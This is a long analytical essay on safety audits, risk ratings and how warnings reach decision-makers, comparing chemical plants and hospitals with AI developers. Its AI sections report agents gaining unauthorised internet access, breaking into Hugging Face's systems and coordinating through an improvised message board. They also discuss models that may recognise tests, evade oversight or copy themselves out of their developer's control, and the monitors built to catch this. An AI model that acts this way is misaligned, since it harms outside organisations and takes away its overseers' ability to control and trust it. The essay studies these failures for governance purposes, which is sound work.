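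In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), a paper on safety auditing in Australia, Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe criticised paperwork done for its own sake, auditors who lacked independence or competence, and the practice of giving each audit a score. Scores cause trouble particularly where managers' bonuses depend on them. A site manager who will lose money if the score falls from 91 to 88 has a reason to argue about the wording of a finding, and the auditor has a reason to choose less contentious wording.

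*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), a companion study by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examines how investigators judge the audits that came before major accidents. Investigators often fault these audits for missing something. But a better audit would have prevented the accident only if it had found the hazard, managers had repaired it, and the repair had worked. If each step had a 70% chance of success, the chance of preventing the accident would have been only about one in three.

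A reasonable defence of auditing is that regulators, neighbours and shareholders can't inspect a plant themselves and would otherwise have to take the company's word that it is safe. Missing paperwork can also be a real problem. If nobody has a test record for the high-pressure alarm, nobody knows whether it works. The finding becomes trivial only if the plant responds by filling in the form without testing the alarm.

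Accident investigations also leave out the audits that prevented an accident. An audit checks whether the plant's own inspections would find hazards, and isn't supposed to find every hazard itself. An auditor can test those inspections partly by picking a few safeguards and asking to see them work. Suppose all 40 relief valves are recorded as having passed, but three of the five tested for the auditor stay shut when they should open. The auditor then knows that those three valves are faulty and that the inspection records are unreliable.

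### Findings about AI models

AI developers publish many of their findings about model behaviour in system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes system cards as technical reports on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys an AI system, including its safety tests and limitations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, where it uses such findings to argue for an overall risk rating.

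Some individual findings are as specific as the one about the valve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

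Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and no other incident of similar severity turned up. The account is useful because it shows readers how much the company searched and one way the search went wrong.

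These counts are harder to turn into a rating. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, but with so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000, even if the search had caught everything and the tests were independent. The rate would also apply only to this kind of test, so it wouldn't give the chance that Claude does something similar when an ordinary company asks it to tidy a database.

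There are no incidents to count for the worst harms. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something hasn't happened in a number of independent trials, its highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A developer that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That still allows for 300 failures if customers use the model a million times.

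Engineers have a similar problem with rare explosions, but they can look up how often relief valves stick, because plants have used similar valves for decades. An AI developer replaces its models every few months, and each new one may behave differently. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which a valve can't do. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers currently believe. If so, running more tests of the same kind would make the result more precise without making it more accurate.

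### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer can rate a danger without failure rates. Part of the report covers misalignment, and its definition is reproduced in thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model's internal processing is misaligned if it can influence what the model produces and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Honest mistakes and careless code don't count.

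The report lists eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to computers outside Anthropic's control. It sorts the risk by whether Anthropic already knows of the misalignment and whether the misalignment appears broadly or only in particular situations. For each type, it considers the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. This is a risk matrix with a third factor, but the report mostly rates the factors in words rather than numbers, for example calling unknown severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely".

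Small differences in how readers interpret words can become large when they multiply the resulting estimates. Suppose one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 10%, and they think safeguards would fail to stop 5% and 50% of the harm, respectively. The first reader gets 1 in 2,000 and the second gets 1 in 20, a hundredfold difference, even though both agree with every sentence of the finding.

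As with the valve and the alarm, the factors also depend on each other. The first claim in the report's argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to evade the company's oversight undetected. As thezvi points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The company would then be wrong about both how often misalignment occurs and how much of the harm it would catch.

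In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "very low". In July it gave the same rating to a new model, Claude Opus 5, partly by comparing it with an earlier one, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 posed very low risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. This is a sensible way to save work, but any mistake in Fable 5's rating carries over to Opus 5's.

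The August report raised the rating to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It said its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating because it was less certain. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic kept the new rating and gave the same reason.

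A developer can be right to raise a rating without changing the argument for the old one. Suppose it is 90% confident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and thinks there is a 10% chance that its argument is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 9,200, roughly eleven times the developer's best estimate. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so an incident that makes an error in it seem more likely should raise the rating, even if nobody can yet say which step failed.

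A more serious objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the change means because, as thezvi notes, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. He would lean towards "medium", but without definitions he and the company can't tell whether they disagree about the danger or only about the word. He also points out that "very low" should never have been an option for the overall rating, because the report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

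Anthropic could fix much of this by attaching a rough range to each word, such as less than 1 in 10,000 a year for "very low". The number would be a guess, but people could argue with it and see whether the company later moved the boundary. It would also help to say in advance what evidence would raise the rating and what the company would do differently as a result. In many plants, for example, a red finding comes with a deadline. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which covered the higher rating, reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

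A rating also covers only what the reviewers examined. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the original report overlooked traffic on which some classifiers had not been running. Outside reviewers may also judge the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

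### A model's review of the report

Before publishing, Anthropic asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the part of the draft about misalignment. According to The Next Web, the company gave the model access to internal documents, its code and staff discussions on Slack, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

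The result, which Anthropic printed in the report, opens by acknowledging that a Claude model is assessing claims about Claude models. It calls the draft candid and largely faithful to the internal record, and then makes three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked in.
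- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published an abstract version.

The second criticism matters for the rating because a model trained on a test may pass it by having learned the expected answers. The pass would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

The review also states that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This statement is the only published evidence of the disagreement, and it doesn't include either side's arguments. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail, but it published the report without doing so.

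An AI model that reviews a draft report against internal records can find places where the two don't match. It can read far more internal material in 24 minutes than a person could, and an outside reviewer may never get to see that material. Its criticisms are useful even to someone who distrusts the model, because staff can check them, for example by finding out whether the evaluations leaked into the training data.

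The favourable part of the review is much weaker evidence. The rating concerns whether the model is secretly misaligned. An honest model would call a fair draft candid, but a deceptive one would have every reason to do the same. If both would call it candid 90% of the time, that praise should not change anyone's opinion about which kind of model wrote it. The model may also share blind spots with the people who trained it, or miss things that nobody at the company wrote down.

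The model also isn't independent in the way an internal auditor is. Anthropic trained it, chose the question, decided what it could read and controlled what went into the report. The company printed three criticisms, which suggests it wanted more than praise, but outsiders can't tell whether it ran the review more than once or what the redacted incident was.

Anthropic could at least measure how good the model is at finding errors. Staff could put 20 known errors into a draft, such as a wrong count or a missing incident, and see how many the model reports. A review with few criticisms would be fairly good evidence that the draft matched the records if the model had found 18 of them, but very weak evidence if it had found six. The test would work only for errors that staff can think of, and a deceptive model might report all 20 while staying silent about its own behaviour.

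## Getting a finding to someone who can act on it

The inspector at the invented plant can record that the relief valve stayed shut at 13 bar, but he can't buy a new valve or empty the tank. His finding has to reach someone who can. It usually passes through several people first, and some of them have reasons to make it sound less urgent.

### How a warning weakens on the way up

The inspector sends his finding to the manager of the tank unit, who gives it one line in a monthly report: "RV-4 due for replacement." Only one of the site's 40 relief valves has a recorded fault, so the site manager tells head office that 97.5% are in good order. Head office combines this with figures from eleven other sites and shows the board a chart that marks pressure equipment green. Nobody has lied, but the board can't learn from the chart that two operators work beside a tank that could burst.

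The board of a company with twelve sites can't read every inspection report, so somebody has to summarise them. Percentages work well for similar faults, such as worn handrails, but they hide the single fault that could kill someone. The company could exempt such faults from summarising, for example by sending the board the inspector's own words whenever only one safeguard remains between a fault and a death. A well-run company should have few such findings a year, so the directors would have little extra to read.

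The unit manager has a more personal reason to soften the news. He controls the maintenance budget, has an output target, and writes the report on the condition of his unit. If he writes that the tank is dangerous, he'll have to explain why he hasn't repaired it, and he may lose a week's production. He can avoid this without hiding anything, by asking for a second test or describing the valve as "under review" for three months. A safety engineer should therefore be able to send the finding to head office without the unit manager's approval, as long as the manager can add his comments.

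Staff on duty may see the danger first but have no clear authority to stop the work. An operator on a night shift might get an alarm that is a true warning only one time in 20. If stopping the unit costs £50,000 and an accident would cost £10 million, ignoring the alarm costs £500,000 on average, so the company should want him to stop every time. But 19 times out of 20 he will be wrong, and somebody will ask him why he lost £50,000. He will probably wait or phone a supervisor unless his managers have told him in writing that he may stop the unit and that they won't punish him for a false alarm. It is safer to decide in advance which alarms require a stop, so that the operator only has to follow a rule.

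### What hospital boards receive

Saskia van Gelderen and colleagues (2017) examined how safety findings reach the people in charge of Dutch hospitals in *Evaluation of the organisation and effectiveness of internal audits to govern patient safety in hospitals*. In 2012 they sent a questionnaire to all 89 hospitals, and 68 of those that replied ran internal audits. They also interviewed 43 people at six hospitals, including directors, auditors and heads of audited departments.

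A Dutch hospital has a board of directors, which runs the hospital, and a board of supervisors, which oversees the directors. The directors commission the audits, and teams of employees audit departments other than their own. The teams read documents, interview staff and look around, then write a report with recommendations.

At four of the six hospitals, directors didn't routinely see the full report on every department. Two of these boards got only the headlines. A third got a letter of recommendations and could ask the department for the report behind it. The fourth got headlines for everything and full reports only on supporting departments. The boards at the other two hospitals got the full reports.

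Directors valued the audits partly because the interviews revealed what the researchers call soft signals, such as poor cooperation between staff or an unsafe culture. These signals often explained why something was going wrong, but many were left out of even the full reports because they were hard to turn into facts an auditor could record. One interviewee thought an audit should begin by asking people why they liked working in their department, and said the answer was "not something you can write down in three sentences".

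If an auditor writes that the nurses on a ward are afraid of the head surgeon, the surgeon will ask for proof, and the nurses may be easy to identify. Omitting the finding protects them from the surgeon, but then the directors don't get the warning. The auditor could instead tell the directors in person and keep a written record that he told them, leaving the details out of the record. The directors then at least couldn't claim later that nobody had raised the problem.

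The hospitals had a sensible rule that departments made their own improvements unless patients were in immediate danger or the repair needed the board, for instance because the directors had to approve replacing old equipment. When a serious finding did reach the directors, they could act fast. After an audit found a problem with how medication was double-checked, one board told the department that it had to change by the next day.

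The supervisors were even further removed, usually hearing only the main points from the directors they were meant to oversee, although the directors did tell them about critical incidents. Some distance is reasonable, because supervisors who followed every department would end up doing the directors' job. But it also meant a director could decide how bad an audit sounded before the supervisors heard about it.

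Audits were also infrequent. Two-thirds of the hospitals audited each department once every four years, and only 9% did so every year. With a four-year cycle, a problem that starts at a random moment exists for an average of two years before the next audit.

The directors considered the audits effective, but this is weak evidence that they were. The researchers interviewed only five directors, who were judging a system that directors had commissioned, and they didn't measure whether fewer patients came to harm. The complaint about missing soft signals is more convincing because it came from people who otherwise liked the audits.

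### How an internal audit function is set up

The Dutch auditors reported to the people who ran the hospital. In the strict sense, an internal audit function reports to the board that oversees those people, and the board controls the function's budget and its head's job. If the chief executive controlled that budget, they could weaken the audits by cutting it, without having to suppress any particular finding.

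Auditors' pay matters for the same reason. Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors at an AI developer work separately from the product and safety teams and have no incentives tied to developing or releasing models. An auditor who gets a bonus when a model launches on time is in much the same position as the unit manager with an output target.

The direct line to the board exists because most directors of a large company work part-time and know mainly what its executives tell them. Schuett points out that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. In his account, the chief risk officer, the senior manager responsible for risk, reports how large the risks are, and the audit executive reports how far the board can trust that assessment. At the invented plant, the risk officer might tell the board that 39 of 40 relief valves are in good order. The audit executive would add that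 inspectors had tested only eight of them.

Auditors can only do their job if managers can't choose what they see. Under the professional standards that Gomez and colleagues describe, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, systems, property and people they need. Without enough access, they may offer only limited assurance, a weaker statement about whether the controls work, and they should explain what limited it. This explanation is useful to a board even when they find nothing wrong, because the board should decide differently if it knows, for example, that the site manager wouldn't let the auditors test the valves.

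Under the same standards, the auditors must reassess the organisation's risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. They typically audit high-risk areas annually and may leave low-risk ones for two or three years. Internal audit is therefore too slow to be the main route for an urgent warning. It is more useful for checking in advance whether such a warning would get through. For example, an auditor could ask five night-shift operators which alarms allow them to stop the unit, and report a finding to the board if they all give different answers.

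### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett notes that the people who build a model often evaluate it too. They want to release it soon, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Internal auditors could attend the discussion of results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check how the developer decides which dangers to test for, since a capability that nobody tests produces no findings.

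The same pressure affects promises to pause. Several developers have committed to stop developing or releasing a model if their safeguards aren't good enough for what it can do. Because a pause is so expensive, the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. An auditor could interview those staff and read their documents to see whether their assessment was more than a formality.

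Schuett also thinks boards need better information because some of them can make very large decisions. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. He soon returned, and directors who had voted against him left. OpenAI then adopted a safety framework that let the new board overrule management on certain decisions. Directors can make only limited use of that power if they know only what management has told them. Schuett doesn't claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome in 2023, since many of the details aren't public.

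He adds that whistleblowers could take their concerns to auditors. An engineer could show the auditors confidential material without sending it outside the company, and they wouldn't answer to the manager she was complaining about.

Schuett accepts that internal auditors take up senior researchers' time and may delay a release by weeks or months if they find a flaw in the risk assessment. But he argues that a delay can be in the company's own interest, and gives the example of Google's parent company, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. Investors could see those mistakes, however. If a company releases a model early with a dangerous flaw that nobody outside the company knows about, its share price won't fall in response. Schuett's argument is therefore weakest for hidden flaws, where internal audit is most important.

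He also acknowledges that senior managers can find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. A developer should therefore use outside auditors as well. Internal audit also depends on the skill of its staff, and few people know both auditing and AI. An auditor who doesn't understand how a test works can confirm that somebody ran it but can't judge whether it would have found the danger.

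The research that Schuett cites links internal audit to better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud at ordinary companies. It doesn't show that internal audit gets dangerous faults repaired sooner. Nobody could have tested this at AI developers, because none of them seemed to have an internal audit function when he wrote.

### What the auditors would examine

Gomez and colleagues turned the idea into a set of practical choices in December 2025. They divide the possible work into three levels:

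- Model-level audits check the model itself, for example whether a classifier really blocks dangerous requests. They give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly.
- System-level audits check what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents. Auditors can borrow established methods from computer security, and the results last longer.
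- Governance-level audits check who makes decisions, what they know and how staff pass concerns upwards. They are the cheapest and cause the least disruption.

A company could pass a governance audit and still be unsafe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but left known weaknesses in its software unrepaired. Attackers used them in 2017. An auditor who only read the procedures would have missed the unrepaired weaknesses, and one who only tested the software might not have learned why nobody had repaired them, so the levels of audit work better together.

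A developer can staff its internal audit with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or have an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists. In-house auditors know the company and can safely see secret material, but outsiders may suspect them of protecting their employer. An outside firm looks more independent, but it has to receive sensitive information and may also want to sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues consider the third option the most flexible. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

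Giving auditors access is harder for an AI developer than for a chemical plant because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run a copy without its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues therefore divide the information into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, carries little security risk, so auditors should get all of it. Procedural information describes how the controls are supposed to work. Operational information, from interviews and incident records, is the only way to learn whether staff follow the procedures. Technical information, which includes the weights, system logs and test results, is the most sensitive.

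A developer can give auditors limited access to sensitive material. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, read the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate, and it could use similar arrangements for auditors. Most of what an auditor needs to find out whether warnings reach the right person is less sensitive. An auditor doesn't need to see a model's weights to ask an engineer what happened the last time she reported something.

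### Whether any developer has one

The public evidence suggests that no frontier developer has a complete internal audit function, although a company could have one without announcing it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, scored five companies in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) on whether an internal audit function was involved in governing AI. One company scored 25% and the other four scored zero. Scores were higher, from zero to 75%, for having a system to report risks to senior management and the board. So some boards were probably getting regular risk reports but had no one independent to tell them whether the reports were right.

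The situation had not obviously changed a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit, create an executive risk officer role and make clear who has authority over decisions.

Some companies have parts of this arrangement. Anthropic has a team whose job is to demonstrate how its safety methods could fail. According to Gomez and colleagues, the company also asked METR, the outside evaluator, to review its analysis of whether its models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions rather than inspecting the underlying evidence. Both provide useful criticism, but neither is a permanent team that answers to the board and can investigate whatever it chooses.

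European rules may push developers to do more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages the most serious risks adequately, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company chooses who does the assessment, so it can comply without creating an internal audit function.

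### OpenAI's warnings from May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the models could hack, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in the models it offers customers. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that includes what its staff had noticed before the break-in.

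| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | Incident responders | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
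| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed, then evidence that agents had taken control of the service | Incident responders and their leaders | Take the service offline, cancel the agents' credentials and block known weaknesses |
| 7 July | No new signal | OpenAI doesn't name who approved the restart | Resume the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | None |
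| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Security staff | Investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to the intrusion | Investigators | Tell Hugging Face and start containing the agents |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

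By the time of the break-in, the team that noticed the agents in May had known about the models' behaviour for more than six weeks. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the leaders handling the incident of 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the message board eight days earlier, on 27 June. So the information didn't pass from one team to another, and then didn't reach the leaders within incident response.

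The decision of 27 June is understandable because the agents were taking a hacking test, so activity that looked like hacking was expected. Once the responders knew which test the activity came from, they could reasonably feel that they had explained it. But they couldn't tell from that alone whether the agents were still inside the test.

OpenAI doesn't explain whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves, or whether they asked anybody more senior. If they couldn't, OpenAI had given that authority to the wrong people. If they could, they had the same problem as the night-shift operator, because stopping the test would have had an immediate downside and letting it run seemed to have none. Letting it run would also be much harder to excuse if this was the only alert of its kind than if it was one of hundreds that month and looked routine.

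By 5 July the leaders had clear evidence of a serious problem, and they acted on it the same day. But they treated it mainly as a fault in the service. They closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing two days later with agents that were still inclined to look for new ones. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. The leaders needed the May finding about the agents' behaviour to recognise that inclination.

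OpenAI accepts that it should have done better. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its shorter account that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the same events as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on, but relies on OpenAI's report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently, but according to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The published account of who knew what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI, whose own decisions are in question.

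Internal audit probably couldn't have intervened in time. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and the break-in came only two weeks after the June alert. Auditors might have helped if they had reviewed incident response in the spring and asked who could stop a test and which findings about agents had to reach that person. They would have needed only interviews and incident records.

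### The staff who asked for more monitoring

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the intrusion, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times investigation *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. In emails that the reporters saw, the employees wrote that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the version of the article that DT Next carried. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

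In this case, the warning reached people who could have paid for more monitoring or delayed the tests. If the account is right, they knowingly postponed acting, and a better reporting line wouldn't have helped. After the May sighting, the reporting did fail, because the people with authority never understood what the team had seen.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some AI development. These statements don't answer the claim about the emails, because a company can have a reporting channel and still put the release date first. However, the employees were anonymous, and the executives may have had reasons that the article doesn't give. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

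OpenAI's findings suggest the warning was well founded. The company had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans, but it wasn't running them on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The version available at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI improved the programs' ability to spot this kind of behaviour during the investigation. The finding is still strong evidence that monitoring was worth asking for, whether or not the two employees had these programs in mind.

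People outside OpenAI also had trouble getting through. DT Next describes how Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, used the company's official reporting scheme to report a flaw that could have exposed users' private conversations. Little happened until he contacted friends at OpenAI and its head of security directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw, and Wardle said the people he reached were responsive. But a researcher without friends at the company might still have been waiting. When official reports get attention only if the reporter can also contact staff directly, managers overestimate how many problems they would hear about.

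### OpenAI's new rules on alerts

After the intrusion, OpenAI changed how it responds when its monitors flag an agent. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. As of August, the pause still depended on staff, but OpenAI is building a system to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. Its longer-term aim is to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

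Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless somebody establishes that nothing is wrong, whereas in June the test continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. The responders confirmed that the activity behind the June alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. Even if notification and checking together had taken the full hour, that would have been quick compared with an intrusion that developed over several days.

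Much now depends on which alerts count as severe. The responders in June evidently didn't consider theirs serious, and people under pressure to finish a test could make the same judgement again. OpenAI says it is writing a framework that will define which behaviours require escalation and how to respond. It names unauthorised coordination between agents as one example, which would cover the message board. It also plans to specify who may pause a test and who may approve restarting it. Restart approval matters as much as the power to pause, because the tests of 5 July stopped and the intrusion happened after they resumed.

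A warning that reaches OpenAI's senior levels can still fail to change a decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the models and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. A board committee oversees safety and security. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the group. But someone has to make the final decision, and a group that always says no could block reasonable work. OpenAI could instead let its leaders override the group but require them to send its objection, unedited, to the board committee before the work goes ahead.

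The rules also do nothing about behaviour that the monitors miss. In September 2026, according to DT Next, OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review of past activity had found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected. The company paused training of its most advanced models. It then announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns.

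## Deciding whether to repair now, postpone or accept the risk

A manager who has a clear finding and a budget can repair the hazard now, stop the equipment until the repair is complete, postpone the repair under conditions, or accept the risk.

### What speaks for each option

Replacing the rusty relief valve now would mean stopping the tank unit this week and taking the repair crew off its other work. Repairing immediately is usually right if the repair costs little compared with the possible harm, or if nobody knows how bad the hazard is. But stopping and restarting a chemical unit is itself dangerous, so a plant that stopped for every small defect could become less safe.

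If a replacement valve takes three weeks to arrive, the plant can empty the tank and wait. This removes the hazard immediately and gives managers a strong reason to chase the supplier, because the plant loses production every day it is idle. Stopping is the right choice if an accident could kill people and no temporary protection is good enough. It is harder to justify where people depend on the equipment. For example, closing a hospital's only operating theatre over a ventilation fault may harm more patients than the fault would.

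A manager who postpones the repair should let the unit run only until a fixed date, with an interim measure in place and an owner. The decision should also state what would stop the unit sooner, such as pressure above 6 bar or a failed alarm test. Any extension should need approval from someone more senior than the person who allowed the first delay. Otherwise the second postponement will be easier to get than the first, because people will be used to running the unit with the faulty valve.

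Accepting the risk is reasonable if the repair would achieve very little, for instance because the plant will scrap the tank in two months. Whoever signs the acceptance should have authority over the whole possible loss, not just the price of the repair. A unit manager who can approve $50,000 of spending shouldn't be able to accept a hazard that could cost $500 million. The acceptance should also expire, so that somebody has to review the risk if the plant keeps the tank.

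### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a repair costs $4 million and removes a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost $500 million. If the company pays 8% a year to borrow money, postponing the repair for a year saves it $320,000. The expected loss from the delay is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, which is the average loss per company if many companies took the same gamble. That is nearly $16 of expected loss for every dollar saved.

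Dividing the saving by the possible loss gives a break-even accident chance of 0.064% a year, or about 1 in 1,560. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the accident is less likely than that.

If the company postpones the repair five times, it saves about $1.6 million and has a 4.9% chance of the accident (1 − 0.99⁵). Out of 100 companies that did this, about 95 would save the money and have no accident, and their managers would probably conclude that they had judged the risk well. A manager who is asked each January for one more year never sees the 4.9% figure, so a request for an extension should show the total risk since the first postponement.

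The answer can change if the repair means stopping production. Suppose a special stop costs $14 million, but the plant will shut down anyway in four months and could do the work then at no extra cost. Waiting would save about $14.1 million, and the expected loss over the four months is about $1.7 million, so on these figures it is sensible to wait. If the plant later cancels the planned shutdown, waiting is no longer sensible and the approval to postpone should lapse.

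### What the sum leaves out

The $500 million may cover only damage, lost production and compensation. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so if the accident would kill 15 people, the company should add at least $150 million. That lowers the break-even chance only slightly, to about 0.05%. But the people who might die haven't agreed to the risk, and they get none of the $320,000.

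The company may not have to pay for most of the harm. Suppose insurers, neighbours and taxpayers would bear $475 million of the loss, leaving the company with $25 million. The company's expected loss from a year's delay would then be $250,000, which is less than it saves by delaying. On average it would gain by postponing the repair every year, even though the expected loss to everyone combined would be far larger than the savings.

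The 1% is also an estimate. In this example it could be 15 times too high without changing the answer, but errors matter more when the estimate is near the break-even chance. As with Anthropic's risk rating, a small chance of a much higher risk can then matter more than the best estimate. If the engineers put the chance at 0.05% but see a 1 in 10 possibility that it is really 1%, the average is 0.145%, more than twice the break-even chance. Including that possibility would change a manager's decision from waiting to repairing.

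### The British test

British law can require an employer to make a repair even when it costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported section of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out the precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

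The law doesn't give a number for "grossly" disproportionate. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis mentions factors from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 10, a company could refuse a precaution only if it cost more than ten times the expected benefit.

The same reasoning can apply to the date of a repair. In the planned shutdown example, waiting four months saves about 8.5 times the expected loss, so the plant could wait under a factor of 3 but not under a factor of 10. If an interim measure made the accident ten times less likely, the saving would be about 85 times the expected loss, and the plant could wait under even the strictest factor.

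Engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a repair's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and a company that underestimates the risk can wrongly conclude that it is. But the test puts the burden on whoever wants to leave the hazard alone. In a criminal case, the employer has to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable. HSE also doesn't accept a shortage of money as a reason for a company to do less than a richer one with the same hazard.

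### Texas City: the drum that BP didn't replace

BP acquired the Texas City refinery, near Houston, when it merged with the oil company Amoco in 1999. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed 370 people. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), presents its findings on who knew what.

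The explosion happened at a unit that raised the octane of petrol. When pressure in the unit's tower rose too high, relief valves released the contents into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a tall stack open to the air. A flare system would have caught liquid and burned off vapour. Amoco's safety standard, which BP kept, banned new drums of this type and required refineries to replace existing ones whenever they made major modifications. The refinery passed up several chances to replace its drum.

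| Date | Opportunity | Why the drum stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Amoco's planners proposed eliminating open stacks | Regulators seemed unlikely to require it, so Amoco gave it no separate funding |
| 1993 | A wider project would have replaced all the stacks with flares | It would have cost $400 million |
| 1997 | The refinery replaced the worn-out drum and stack | It fitted another open stack |
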